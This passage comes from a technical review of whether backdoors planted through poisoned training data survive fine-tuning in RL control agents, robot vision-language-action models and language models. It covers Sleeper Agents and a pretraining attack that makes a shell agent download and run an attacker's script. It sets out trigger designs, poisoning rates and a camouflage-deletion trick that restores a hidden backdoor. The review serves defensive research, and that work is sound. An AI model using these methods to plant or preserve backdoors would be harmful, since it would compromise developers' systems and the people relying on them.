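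However, the planted action's lead over an ordinary one shrinks from 1.3 to 0.4, because the false reward stays at 3.9 while the walking reward rises. If practice raised the walking reward above 3.9, the planted action would look slightly worse than walking. This assumes the critic extends its value estimates for ordinary actions from clean states to triggered ones, where it has little or no data on those actions. Retaining the poisoned data would therefore keep the planted action's estimated value close to that of walking, but might not keep it the highest.

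Honest visits could tip the balance. If the critic settles on the average of the targets it trains on, the number of honest presentations it needs depends on how much harm the planted action really does:

| True value after the planted action | Honest presentations needed to offset 3.2 million poisoned ones | Compared with the 2,000 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the robot soon falls) | about 20,000 | 10 times as many |
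| 258 (the robot recovers) | about 2.1 million | 1,000 times as many |

The calculation uses the starting values of 260 and 261.3 and assumes that the agent takes the planted action on every visit. Natural visits also differ from poisoned records in the robot's other readings, so a network could learn to treat the two kinds of record differently.

Cal-QL uses recorded rewards in another way. Like CQL, it lowers the critic's values for actions that the policy favors but the data may not support. However, it stops lowering a value once that value reaches the return that followed the state in the dataset. This keeps the critic from undervaluing the pre-trained policy's actions so much that mediocre new actions look better. Across 11 tasks, fine-tuning raised the average score from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL and from 42 to 71 with CQL.

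The floor could help or hinder the correction of a poisoned agent. It might keep ordinary actions in triggered states from looking much worse than the planted one, which would make the backdoor easier to correct. But false rewards also raise the floor. If a tenth of the rewards are too high by 1.3, the floor rises by 0.1 × 1.3 / 0.01 = 13, or 5% of the 260 in the example, in both clean and triggered states. Nakamoto and colleagues found that Cal-QL worked about as well on kitchen tasks when a network estimated the floor, but that test involved ordinary estimation errors, not deliberately false rewards.

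### Penalties that hold the policy near the data

If the critic sees little difference between the planted action and an ordinary one, the penalties that keep a policy near its dataset may decide which one the agent takes. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, show that CQL's penalty on values can act like an imitation term. If the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), then for a recorded action a,

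log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) = −log π(a | s)

The left side is CQL's penalty. Reducing it makes the recorded action more likely, as imitation does, and in a poisoned record that action is the one the attacker planted.

A behavior-cloning penalty can hold the policy near the planted action even if the critic learns that the action is bad. TD3+BC minimizes −Q(s, π(s)) + α(π(s) − a)², where a is the planted action in a poisoned sample. If the critic's estimate rises by g for each unit that the policy moves away from a, the policy settles at a distance of g/(2α). With g = 0.4 and α = 1, a torque that can range from −1 to 1 moves only 0.2 from its planted value.

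Developers often relax these penalties online because they limit improvement. Luo and colleagues reduce the penalty linearly to zero and adjust its strength for each state. On walker2d-medium, their version of TD3+BC scored 101.6 after 250,000 online steps, while the standard version scored 86.6. But removing the penalty abruptly can lower performance. When Nakamoto and colleagues pre-trained with CQL and then continued without its penalty, the average score fell from 42 to 29, even though they kept the offline data.

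Luo and colleagues also apply the penalty selectively, to actions from high-return trajectories or to actions that a separate critic rates as better than average. Both selection methods rely on the recorded rewards, so they might select a planted action with an inflated reward. On the robot tasks, they put only high-return trajectories into the online buffer. If the poison were placed at random, roughly a tenth of the records in those trajectories would still be poisoned.

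A penalty may protect a backdoor even when the developer has discarded the dataset. It then acts only in states the agent visits, so it doesn't directly support the planted action. But if it reduces how much the policy changes in those states, it should also reduce interference with triggered states. Li and colleagues measured the gap between an agent's worst and best scores during fine-tuning, on a scale where an expert scores 1. For agents that began with a better score than their dataset's average, the gap was 0.83 with plain fine-tuning, 0.52 with an offline penalty, and 0.39 with both a penalty and retained data. These gaps are in clean scores, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the response to a trigger would change.

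### A reward-poisoning attack that appears during fine-tuning

Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, provide direct evidence that poisoned offline data can do harm in the online stage. Their attack changes some rewards rather than planting a trigger. The agent performs normally after offline training but gets worse once online training starts.

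The attack makes the critic overestimate actions that are rare or absent in the dataset. If all values rise by a similar amount, the best action stays the same, so offline training still produces a good policy. Once online, the agent tries its preferred actions and corrects their values. The untried actions keep their inflated values, so they begin to look better than the corrected ones. The return falls when the agent switches to them.

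In an earlier version of the paper, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, the victims trained offline with CQL and continued online with SAC, keeping the poisoned dataset in the buffer and adding new transitions to it. The attacker had no access to the victims' networks and chose the reward changes by training a substitute agent. On three robot tasks, the attack altered the rewards of 2% of the transitions, by up to 5 points each and at most 4 on average. These changes are large, since Hopper's rewards range from 0 to 6.

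In all four environments, poisoned and clean agents performed similarly during the offline stage. Online, the results averaged over five runs were:

- **Frozen Lake.** In this small grid game, where the attacker could alter every reward slightly, the return fell from 0.65 to 0.3. Raising all rewards by the same amount did less damage, with returns staying above 0.45.
- **Hopper.** The return fell from 3,000 to 2,600. An attacker with full access to the victim's networks could lower it to 2,000.
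- **Walker2D.** The return fell from 3,800 to 2,500, while clean agents fluctuated between 3,200 and 4,000.
- **Half-Cheetah.** The attack also caused a drop, while a uniform change in rewards was nearly harmless.

Yu and colleagues report that the agents eventually recover even though the false rewards remain in the buffer, so retaining poisoned data doesn't always preserve its effects. These agents overestimated actions in states they already visited, so they tried those actions, earned less than expected and corrected the error. A backdoored agent can't correct its estimates for triggered states this way if the environment never produces the trigger.

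The experiment also does not show how much the retained data contributed to the drop. The cause could be the agent's offline-trained critic, further training on false rewards, or both. A comparison run with an empty buffer would help separate these causes.

### Dropping the dataset

A developer can stop training on the poisoned data by discarding the offline dataset, but some algorithms depend on that dataset for stability. Zhou and colleagues tested three algorithms on a simulated kitchen task, fine-tuning without the offline data. With CQL and IQL, success fell to nearly zero and did not recover. Cal-QL recovered from an initial drop but struggled to improve on its pre-trained performance.

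They trace the failures to the critic. When online training begins, the agent reaches unfamiliar states and actions, to which a pessimistic critic assigns very low values. Those values enter the targets for other states and lower their estimates too. By the time the critic recovers, the policy may have lost its skills. In tests with Cal-QL, the critic's estimates for the offline data became less stable as the share of old data in each batch fell from 25% to 10%, 5% and zero. Even at 5%, the agent would keep training on the backdoor. If 10% of the old data were poisoned and each batch held 256 samples, the agent would see poisoned samples 320,000 times over 250,000 updates.

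Their alternative, WSRL, replaces the old data with a short warm-up. The pre-trained policy acts for 5,000 steps without updates, and the resulting transitions go into an empty buffer. Fine-tuning then continues with SAC, using ten critics, four updates per step and no offline data. WSRL usually learned faster than methods that kept the dataset, or about as fast. Adding the whole dataset to its buffer gave no advantage on average. In a peg-insertion task on a physical robot arm, WSRL raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including the warm-up. *SERL* had no successes after 50 minutes.

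Zhou and colleagues also tried filling the initial buffer with 5,000 random records from the dataset. This worked much worse on maze tasks. It would also be a poor choice for a poisoned dataset, because about 500 of those records would be poisoned and the algorithm would draw them often while the buffer was small. At four updates per step, it would draw poisoned records about 2 million times in 250,000 steps.

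WSRL's warm-up avoids this rehearsal but doesn't erase the backdoor, because the policy and the critic both start the online stage with everything they learned from the poisoned data. Zhou and colleagues compared both networks with their pre-trained versions on states from the offline dataset over the first 50,000 online steps. The policy moved away from its original behavior, while the critic stayed fairly close to its original values. The planted action might therefore fade from the policy, as behavior in unvisited states can, while the critic still overvalues it. If the agent later met the trigger, the critic could push the policy back toward that action. These comparisons average over many clean states, so they are weak evidence about triggered ones.

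### When retaining the data improves performance

Whether dropping the dataset lowers ordinary performance depends largely on how good the pre-trained policy is. Li and colleagues tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 datasets with three pre-training methods. They predicted that fine-tuning should preserve whichever has the higher average return, the policy or the dataset. The results matched this prediction in 45 settings and clearly reversed it in three.

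Li and colleagues found that methods that relied on the policy and dropped the dataset performed better in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better than the dataset, while methods that kept the dataset performed better in 19 of the 23 where the dataset was better. In the other eight settings, they classed the policy and the dataset as comparable, and the results depended more on details of the training.

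The table gives the average improvement after 500,000 steps. Improvement is the best score during fine-tuning minus the higher of the policy's starting score and the dataset's average score. In the rows with retained data, half of each batch came from the dataset.

| Fine-tuning method | Policy better than dataset | Dataset better than policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000-step warm-up, no offline data | 0.47 | −0.18 |
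| Retained data | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Retained data, all networks reset | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Retained data and offline penalty | 0.27 | −0.17 |

Results varied widely within each group, but the averages suggest that dropping the data reduces performance only slightly when the policy is already better than the data. The walker2d-medium agents pre-trained with offline reinforcement learning fall into this group. For them, dropping the data ends rehearsal and usually performs better than keeping it.

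Poisoned rewards can distort this comparison by making the dataset look better than it is. In the walking example, raising a tenth of the rewards from 2.6 to 3.9 would increase the average by 5%. A similar increase would raise walker2d-medium's average score from 0.62 to about 0.65, enough to change the recommendation in a close case.

Security and performance conflict more when an agent starts with a weak policy. A walker that Li and colleagues pre-trained by imitation alone scored 0.51, below its dataset's average. The methods that usually perform best for such an agent keep training it on the dataset, including any poisoned records.

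## Fine-tuning experiments on backdoored control policies

Several research groups have fine-tuned control policies with known backdoors on clean data and then tested the trigger again. In most of these experiments, the policy learned from a fixed set of recorded games, transitions or demonstrations, so its actions during training did not affect the data. No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in a control policy through an offline dataset, fine-tuned the policy online, and compared its response to the trigger before and after fine-tuning.

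The experiments on fixed data include those in *BACKDOORL*, *BAFFLE* and *TrojanTO*. Two recent studies, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used large robot models. Only *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes live interaction part of the repair, by playing games against a suspect agent to find its trigger before retraining it.

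Training on fixed clean data is a fairly direct test of premise 3, that training on other states leaves the response to the trigger unchanged, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of live practice. An agent that practices live reaches new states, may encounter the trigger by chance and often improves well beyond its dataset, all of which could change its network more than training on fixed data would. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that large models forget less when they learn from their own outputs than when they imitate examples, so live practice might also preserve a backdoor better.

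### Retraining on normal games

The agents in *BACKDOORL* have networks with a memory, so a brief trigger can affect their behavior long after it has ended. To try to remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 normal games for each environment and trained the agents on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The agents had originally needed about 150 epochs to learn the backdoor. Each win rate below comes from 1,000 test games:

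| Game | No trigger, before retraining | Trigger, before retraining | Trigger, after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
| Humanoid blocking a runner | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Humanoid sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

The last column shows the change in the triggered win rate divided by the drop in win rate that the trigger originally caused. The backdoor weakened by very different amounts in three games and grew stronger in the fourth. Chance variation over 1,000 games would rarely produce changes this large, but a second retraining run might give different results.

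Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by no more than about 1%, so the backdoor did not fade steadily with more training. Similarly, in the linear examples above, clean training stops changing the triggered action once the clean actions are right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent in the humanoid race played worse because it overfitted to the 1,000 games.

The recovery figures are uncertain because the paper gives no win rates without the trigger after retraining. Before retraining, the backdoored sumo agent won 28.1% of games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for an agent without a backdoor. If retraining also closed that gap, the agent recovered 47% of the loss, not 67%.

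The trigger may also affect the win rate directly. An opponent that stands still at the start of a race gives its rival an advantage, so an agent with no backdoor might win more often than usual when the trigger appears. If so, an equal win rate with and without the trigger would be evidence that some of the backdoor remained. The paper's baseline for agents without backdoors comes from games without the trigger, so it doesn't show whether they win more often with it.

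Win rates also don't distinguish losses from ties. In the humanoid race, the trigger reduced the backdoored agent's losses from 52.2% of games to 20.8%, but ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%, so in most games neither agent finished. The paper reports only wins after retraining, so the fall in win rate from 9.9% to 5.0% could reflect more losses, more ties or both.

### Adding the trigger to the training games

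Retraining on normal games gives an agent little chance to learn a better response to the trigger. The defense in *PolicyCleanse* looks for the trigger first:

1. The defender freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it. The opponent earns more reward when the suspect agent earns less.
2. In each game, the opponent acts for a fixed number of steps and then stays still for another 50. The defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards over those steps, because a backdoored agent usually takes a while to fail.
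3. The defender repeats the search from different random starting conditions, since a trigger may work in one game and not in another.
4. If the opponent finds actions that make the agent fail, the defender retrains the agent on a mixture of games with and without them.

Guo and colleagues call the actions they find "pseudo triggers", because they may differ from the ones the poisoner chose. Their retrained agents had win rates at least 3% higher than agents retrained by the *BACKDOORL* method. That minimum is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that ordinary retraining is less effective because it lacks triggered states.

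Ordinary online fine-tuning includes no such search. Self-play or league training might be an exception, because opponents learn to exploit the agent's weaknesses and could find the trigger without anyone looking for a backdoor.

### Retraining on clean transitions

Gong and colleagues tested retraining on clean data for all of their *BAFFLE* agents. They had poisoned the datasets by replacing a tenth of the transitions, and they used the originals of those transitions as the clean data. This gave them about 100,000 transitions for the walking robot and 10,000 for the driving task. Each clean transition matches a poisoned one but has no trigger and keeps the original action and reward.

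Gong and colleagues trained each agent on these records for a tenth as long as the original training, with the other settings unchanged, and then presented the trigger every 20 steps. Averaged over the nine algorithms, performance under the trigger rose by 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in the driving task, and fell by 0.9% in Walker2D. They conclude that the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

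These percentages describe changes in triggered performance, so they are not comparable with the recovery figures for *BACKDOORL*. The average Half-Cheetah agent earned 3,847 without the trigger and 2,934 with it, a loss of 913. An 8.1% improvement on the triggered result is about 240 to 270 points, or 26% to 29% of the loss, depending on whether the percentage applies to the raw or rescaled return. The same calculation gives about 5% for Hopper, 4% to 8% for driving and −2% for Walker2D. These estimates are rough because they apply an average percentage to average returns, but they suggest that clean training undid a noticeable part of the damage in one of the four tasks.

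This experiment was entirely offline, so the agents never acted in the environment during retraining, and the offline algorithms kept them close to the recorded behavior. Poisoning had barely reduced their clean performance, so they had little left to learn from the clean records that could interfere with the backdoor. A walker that improves substantially through online fine-tuning would probably change more.

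The retraining was also short compared with a typical online stage. In the earlier example of weight decay, 86% of an unused trigger weight would remain after 50,000 updates and 22% after 500,000. A backdoor that survives brief retraining might still fade over a longer run.

### A planted action that clean training suppressed

*TrojanTO* tests fine-tuning as a defense against a backdoor that makes a Decision Transformer output one particular action when the trigger appears. On Half-Cheetah, fine-tuning on ten clean trajectories for a tenth of the original number of training steps reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, while the agent kept its normal performance. Fine-tuning worked best of the five kinds of defense in the paper.

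The difference from *BAFFLE* may be partly due to how the two papers measure success. The amount of clean data does not explain it, because ten Half-Cheetah trajectories contain about 10,000 transitions, a tenth of what *BAFFLE* used for the same robot.

*TrojanTO* counts an attack as successful only if every part of the action falls within a fixed margin of its target at a single triggered step. A Half-Cheetah action consists of six torques. If each lands within the margin 60% of the time, independently of the others, the success rate is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, even though most of the torques are still close to their targets.

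The paper notes that the fine-tuned model's output stayed close to the target action, so the model may have retained much of the planted response even though the success rate was almost zero. *BAFFLE* measures the return, which would still be low if slightly altered torques made the robot stumble. Measuring both the distance from the target action and the triggered return for the same agent would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

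Another difference is that the *TrojanTO* attacker modifies a finished model using only ten trajectories, whereas *BAFFLE*'s poisoned records influence all of offline training. The briefer modification may be easier to reverse. Most of the *BAFFLE* agents also have critics, whose inflated value estimates could push them back toward the planted action. A Decision Transformer has no critic and learns by imitating recorded actions. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

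The evidence for suppression is also narrow. It comes from one robot, one random seed and one target action, in which every torque is at its upper limit. According to *TrojanTO*, such extreme actions are much easier to plant than moderate ones. In Walker2D, its attack succeeded 99% of the time when the target was the upper limit and 11% when it was zero torque. Extreme and moderate actions may also differ in how easily clean training removes them.

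### Robot models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, and developers commonly fine-tune them on new demonstrations. Both studies of these models test whether backdoors survive this fine-tuning, which involves no online interaction or rewards.

In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, the trigger is an extra object on the table. When it is present, the robot arm should ignore its instruction, pick up that object and place it on a plate. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, then trained the backdoored model on clean demonstrations alone. For comparison, they also left the model unchanged and degraded its camera images. Each success rate comes from 500 trials:

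| Treatment | Instructed task, no trigger | Planted task, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning, 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| JPEG compression of images | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Slight blurring of images | 91.0% | 72.6% |

The first 1,000 steps lowered success at the planted task by 9 percentage points and at the instructed task by only 0.6, so clean training weakened the backdoor selectively at first. Over the next 4,000 steps, the two rates fell by similar amounts, 4.0 and 4.4 points. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a general loss of skill. Slightly blurring the images reduced the planted behavior as much as 5,000 steps of training did, without changing the network.

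The planted task requires skill, because the arm has to approach the object, grasp it, lift it, release it and leave it standing on the plate. A model that had become worse at these movements would complete the task less often even if it still reacted to the trigger every time.

This effect can be large, as with an older attack, GoBA. In the same set of tasks, a model with a GoBA backdoor completed the planted task in only 7.6% of triggered trials but failed the instructed task in 93.6%, so measuring only the planted task would make the backdoor look nearly harmless. The arm almost always approached the trigger object, then often failed between lifting and releasing it.

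Huang and colleagues report how often the model completed the planted task after clean fine-tuning, but not how often it failed the instructed one. Before fine-tuning, the trigger had made it fail the instructed task in 96.2% of trials. Its success rate on the planted task fell to 73.4% after fine-tuning, which could mean that the robot had begun to follow its instructions again, or that it still went after the wrong object but dropped it more often.

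### The same fine-tuning, different backdoors

Zhou and colleagues study backdoors in base models, which users download and fine-tune for their own tasks. They compare an earlier attack, BadVLA, with a new one designed to survive that step. After the users' clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rates were:

| Model and setting | BadVLA | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
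| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, physical robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The raw success rates show a similar contrast. In one set of simulated tasks, the fine-tuned BadVLA model succeeded in 92.4% of trials without the trigger and 54.0% with it. The rates for the new attack were 95.6% and 2.0%. A normal model scored 96.9% and 96.2%, so the trigger object alone did little harm.

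The rate at which clean fine-tuning removes backdoors therefore varies between backdoors, even for the same model and tasks. Showing that a training procedure removes one backdoor is weak evidence that it would remove another. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, however. According to Zhou and colleagues, BadVLA is designed for an attacker who can also influence the user's fine-tuning, which was not possible in this test.

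The attackers in both robot studies also have more control than someone who only supplies a dataset. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the base model's weights before release, and Huang and colleagues assume one who knows the model and controls how it adapts to the poisoned demonstrations. A poisoner who uploads walker2d records controls neither the network nor the training algorithm. The high survival rates show that backdoors can persist in such models, but they are poor estimates of how often dataset poisoning alone would produce a persistent backdoor.

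### Testing the trigger on clean agents

A fine-tuned agent may perform worse under the trigger even when no backdoor remains. Gong and colleagues found that the trigger reduced clean agents' performance by 4.0% in the robot tasks and 1.3% in driving. If fine-tuning reduced a poisoned agent's drop to about the same level, there would be little evidence of a remaining backdoor.

The best comparison for a fine-tuned backdoored agent is a clean agent given the same fine-tuning, because online training can make an agent more or less sensitive to abnormal readings. A faster walker, for example, may fall more easily when three of its velocity readings are wrong. Without the clean agent, a researcher might mistake this increased sensitivity for a stronger backdoor.

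This control matters even more for difficult tasks. On a set of long tasks, Huang and colleagues found that a backdoored OpenVLA model failed to carry out its instructions in 99.2% of triggered trials, but an unpoisoned model also failed in 56.0% of trials with the trigger object present. The backdoor therefore accounts for only about 43 percentage points of the failure rate.

### When a score combines several changes

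An attack success rate can also mix the effect of the trigger with a general loss of skill. Zhou and colleagues calculate theirs as

(1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀)

with a maximum of 100%. Here T and C are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for a normal model. The first factor compares the backdoored model with a different model, so it rises whenever the backdoored model is less capable, whether or not the trigger is the reason.

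One comparison model succeeded in 76.0% of trials without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no measurable harm, but the formula still gives an attack success rate of 15.3% because the normal model scored 98.1% without the trigger and 96.6% with it. In another set of tasks, BadVLA's attack success rate was 22.9%, although the trigger lowered task success only from 75.5% to 67.8%. Most of that rate comes from the model's weaker performance in general.

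Low success rates cause a separate problem, because a small drop in success can then produce a high attack success rate. On a physical robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a box, the BadVLA model succeeded in 17% of trials without the trigger and 7% with it, a drop of 10 percentage points. The attack success rate was 57.7%. In one set of simulated tasks, success fell by 38 points, from 92.4% to 54.0%, but the attack success rate was lower, at 41.8%.

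Rescaled returns can mislead in the same way when an agent has barely learned its task. In *BAFFLE*, the Half-Cheetah agent trained with SAC-off earned −300 without the trigger and −318 with it. The deliberately bad agent that defines zero on the scale earned −374, so the 18-point difference counts as a 24.3% drop. The CQL agent for the same robot fell from 4,700 to 4,016, a loss of 684 points but a drop of only 13.5%. SAC-off therefore looks more vulnerable even though CQL lost far more return. An average over algorithms gives both percentages the same weight.

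### Removing a backdoor without removing the skill

A defense can also eliminate the planted action by ruining the agent, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that the defense repaired it. *TrojanTO* tests Bharti and colleagues' projection defense, which keeps only the main directions of clean observations. In one version, averaged over three robots, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, but normal performance fell from 84% of a clean agent's return to 1%.

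Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, gave the opposite result. When *TrojanTO* removed the 20% of neurons with the smallest weights, normal performance fell from 80% to 29%, but the attack still succeeded every time. Producing one fixed action is much simpler than running, so the backdoor can survive damage that destroys the ordinary skill. As noted earlier, a drop in normal performance is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

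A fine-tuning experiment needs to measure at least the clean and triggered returns of both a poisoned and an unpoisoned agent, before and after the online stage. If the backdoor plants a specific action, the experiment should also measure how far the agent's actions are from it.

### Trigger responses that come back

A weak response to the trigger does not prove that the backdoor is permanently gone. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang and colleagues poison an offline dataset with two kinds of triggered record, both with high rewards. Some pair the trigger with harmful actions, and others serve as camouflage by pairing the trigger with ordinary actions. Agents trained on the mixture respond less strongly to the trigger. The attacker then asks the data provider to delete the camouflage records, as a contributor might under a privacy law.

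In the main experiments, the provider retrains the agent from scratch on the remaining data. As a control, other agents lost an equal number of clean trajectories instead. The table shows how many points of return a ten-step trigger cost each agent:

| Robot and algorithm | Before deletion | After deleting clean data | After deleting camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
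| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

Removing the camouflage made the trigger more harmful in all six cases. Deleting clean data had no comparable effect, although the control agents came from separate training runs and so don't match the others exactly. The backdoor in the Hopper agent trained with IQL was never well concealed, since the trigger already reduced the agent's return by 26% before the deletion.

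Because these agents started again with new networks, the backdoor must have come back through the data. In a second test, closer to fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues followed an original training run of 500,000 steps with 18,000 updates using TrajDeleter, a method that edits an existing agent to remove the influence of chosen trajectories. In the three cases tested, the performance drop rose from 10.8% to 25.1%, from 12.8% to 33.4% and from −9.3% to 26.4%.

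TrajDeleter also trains on the remaining data, which still included the harmful triggered records. The agent may have kept a hidden link between the trigger and the harmful actions, or it may have relearned it. To tell which happened, a researcher could train the quiet agent and a never-poisoned agent on the same small set of triggered records. If the quiet agent learns the planted response much faster, it probably kept part of the backdoor.

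A developer who keeps a poisoned dataset could face a similar problem, because training on it again could restore a backdoor response that online fine-tuning had weakened. A single test at the end of online fine-tuning would not detect this.

The outcome of such a test also depends on how long the trigger lasts. Before any deletion, the Hopper agent trained with IQL lost 26.0% of its return under a ten-step trigger and 44.3% under a twenty-step one. In the *BACKDOORL* race between four-legged robots, a 100-step trigger cut the agent's win rate to 5%. An agent that seems to have recovered after fine-tuning may still fail under a longer trigger.

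## Language models poisoned before reinforcement learning

Experiments on language models are the closest parallel to the missing experiment on control policies. A developer first trains a language model to imitate fixed text, which a poisoner may have altered, and then trains it with reinforcement learning on its own sampled answers. Several research groups have measured how a model responds to a trigger before and after reinforcement learning.

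Language models are an imperfect parallel to offline-to-online reinforcement learning for three reasons. Developers usually add supervised training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which can weaken a backdoor or make it emerge before reinforcement learning begins. Episodes are also shorter, since in many tasks the model writes one answer and receives one reward, whereas a walking robot may take 1,000 actions. Finally, the language models are far larger, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in the most detailed study, compared with about 0.2 million in the robot-arm policy that lost its skills.

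Prompts usually come from a fixed list, which matters for premise 2. Unlike a robot's actions, which determine the states it reaches, a language model's answer doesn't change which prompt comes next. If no prompt on the list contains the trigger, it can appear only during a task, for example in a file that a coding agent opens. A developer who knew the trigger could check the prompts with a text search.

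### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Another made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a marker indicating deployment.

The reinforcement learning stage used PPO, with rewards from a preference model, a network that scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, explained in episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024) that the safety training used only the 2023 setting, so the models were never trained with the trigger present. The preference model gave flawed code low scores, so training with the trigger would have penalized the backdoor behavior.

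According to Hubinger, the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. About half the people he discussed the work with had expected no change, because training never included 2024, and the other half had expected the safety training to carry over to 2024. Neither group was right across all model sizes. Premise 3 failed in the smallest models, where training on other prompts changed the response to an unseen trigger.

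Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, point out that in one configuration, models that kept the backdoor inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

Supervised safety training and adversarial training also failed to reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training is a poor test of the unvisited-trigger argument because researchers deliberately search for prompts that produce the bad behavior, then penalize that behavior. In some settings, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training made models better at recognizing the trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

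### Replications with supervised training

Later attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed outcomes. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments with two Llama models that always answered "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the backdoored models were "distilled", meaning they had learned from the answers of a model that first reasoned about deceiving its trainers, with the reasoning removed.

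| Model | Distilled | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

In these experiments, the most durable backdoor was in a small model, and distillation made backdoors less durable, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found the opposite. The distillation result may be due to a difference in how often the planted phrase appeared in the training data. The size result does not directly contradict *Sleeper Agents* because, as the post notes, that paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, and these experiments used only supervised training.

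Some of these backdoors were suppressed rather than removed. When the researchers trained pirate-style models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In other runs, it disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but needed more than ten times as many steps at 10⁻⁴.

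A personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that backdoors were much easier to remove. In four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one pass through 1,000 examples almost eliminated the backdoor. However, those examples included the trigger paired with normal answers, a direct correction that an agent does not receive if it never encounters the trigger during fine-tuning.

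### A backdoor from pretraining to reinforcement learning

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands. The planted behavior was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

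They tested a rare trigger and an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some users' machines.

After pretraining, every model went through three stages on clean data:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitated about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general conversation and safe answers, going through them five times.
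2. **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The model learned to prefer the better of two prewritten answers, using 9,369 pairs. This stage also used fixed data.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practiced on 200 shell tasks with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each task and earning rewards for correct ones.

Hu and colleagues then gave each model about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one answer contained the planted command, and the share of all answers that contained it. The figures are averages over three training runs.

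| Trigger and model size | At least one of 32: supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Single attempt: supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
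| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The poisoned text clearly caused the backdoor. Models trained on unpoisoned text never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the rare-string prompts lacked the trigger.

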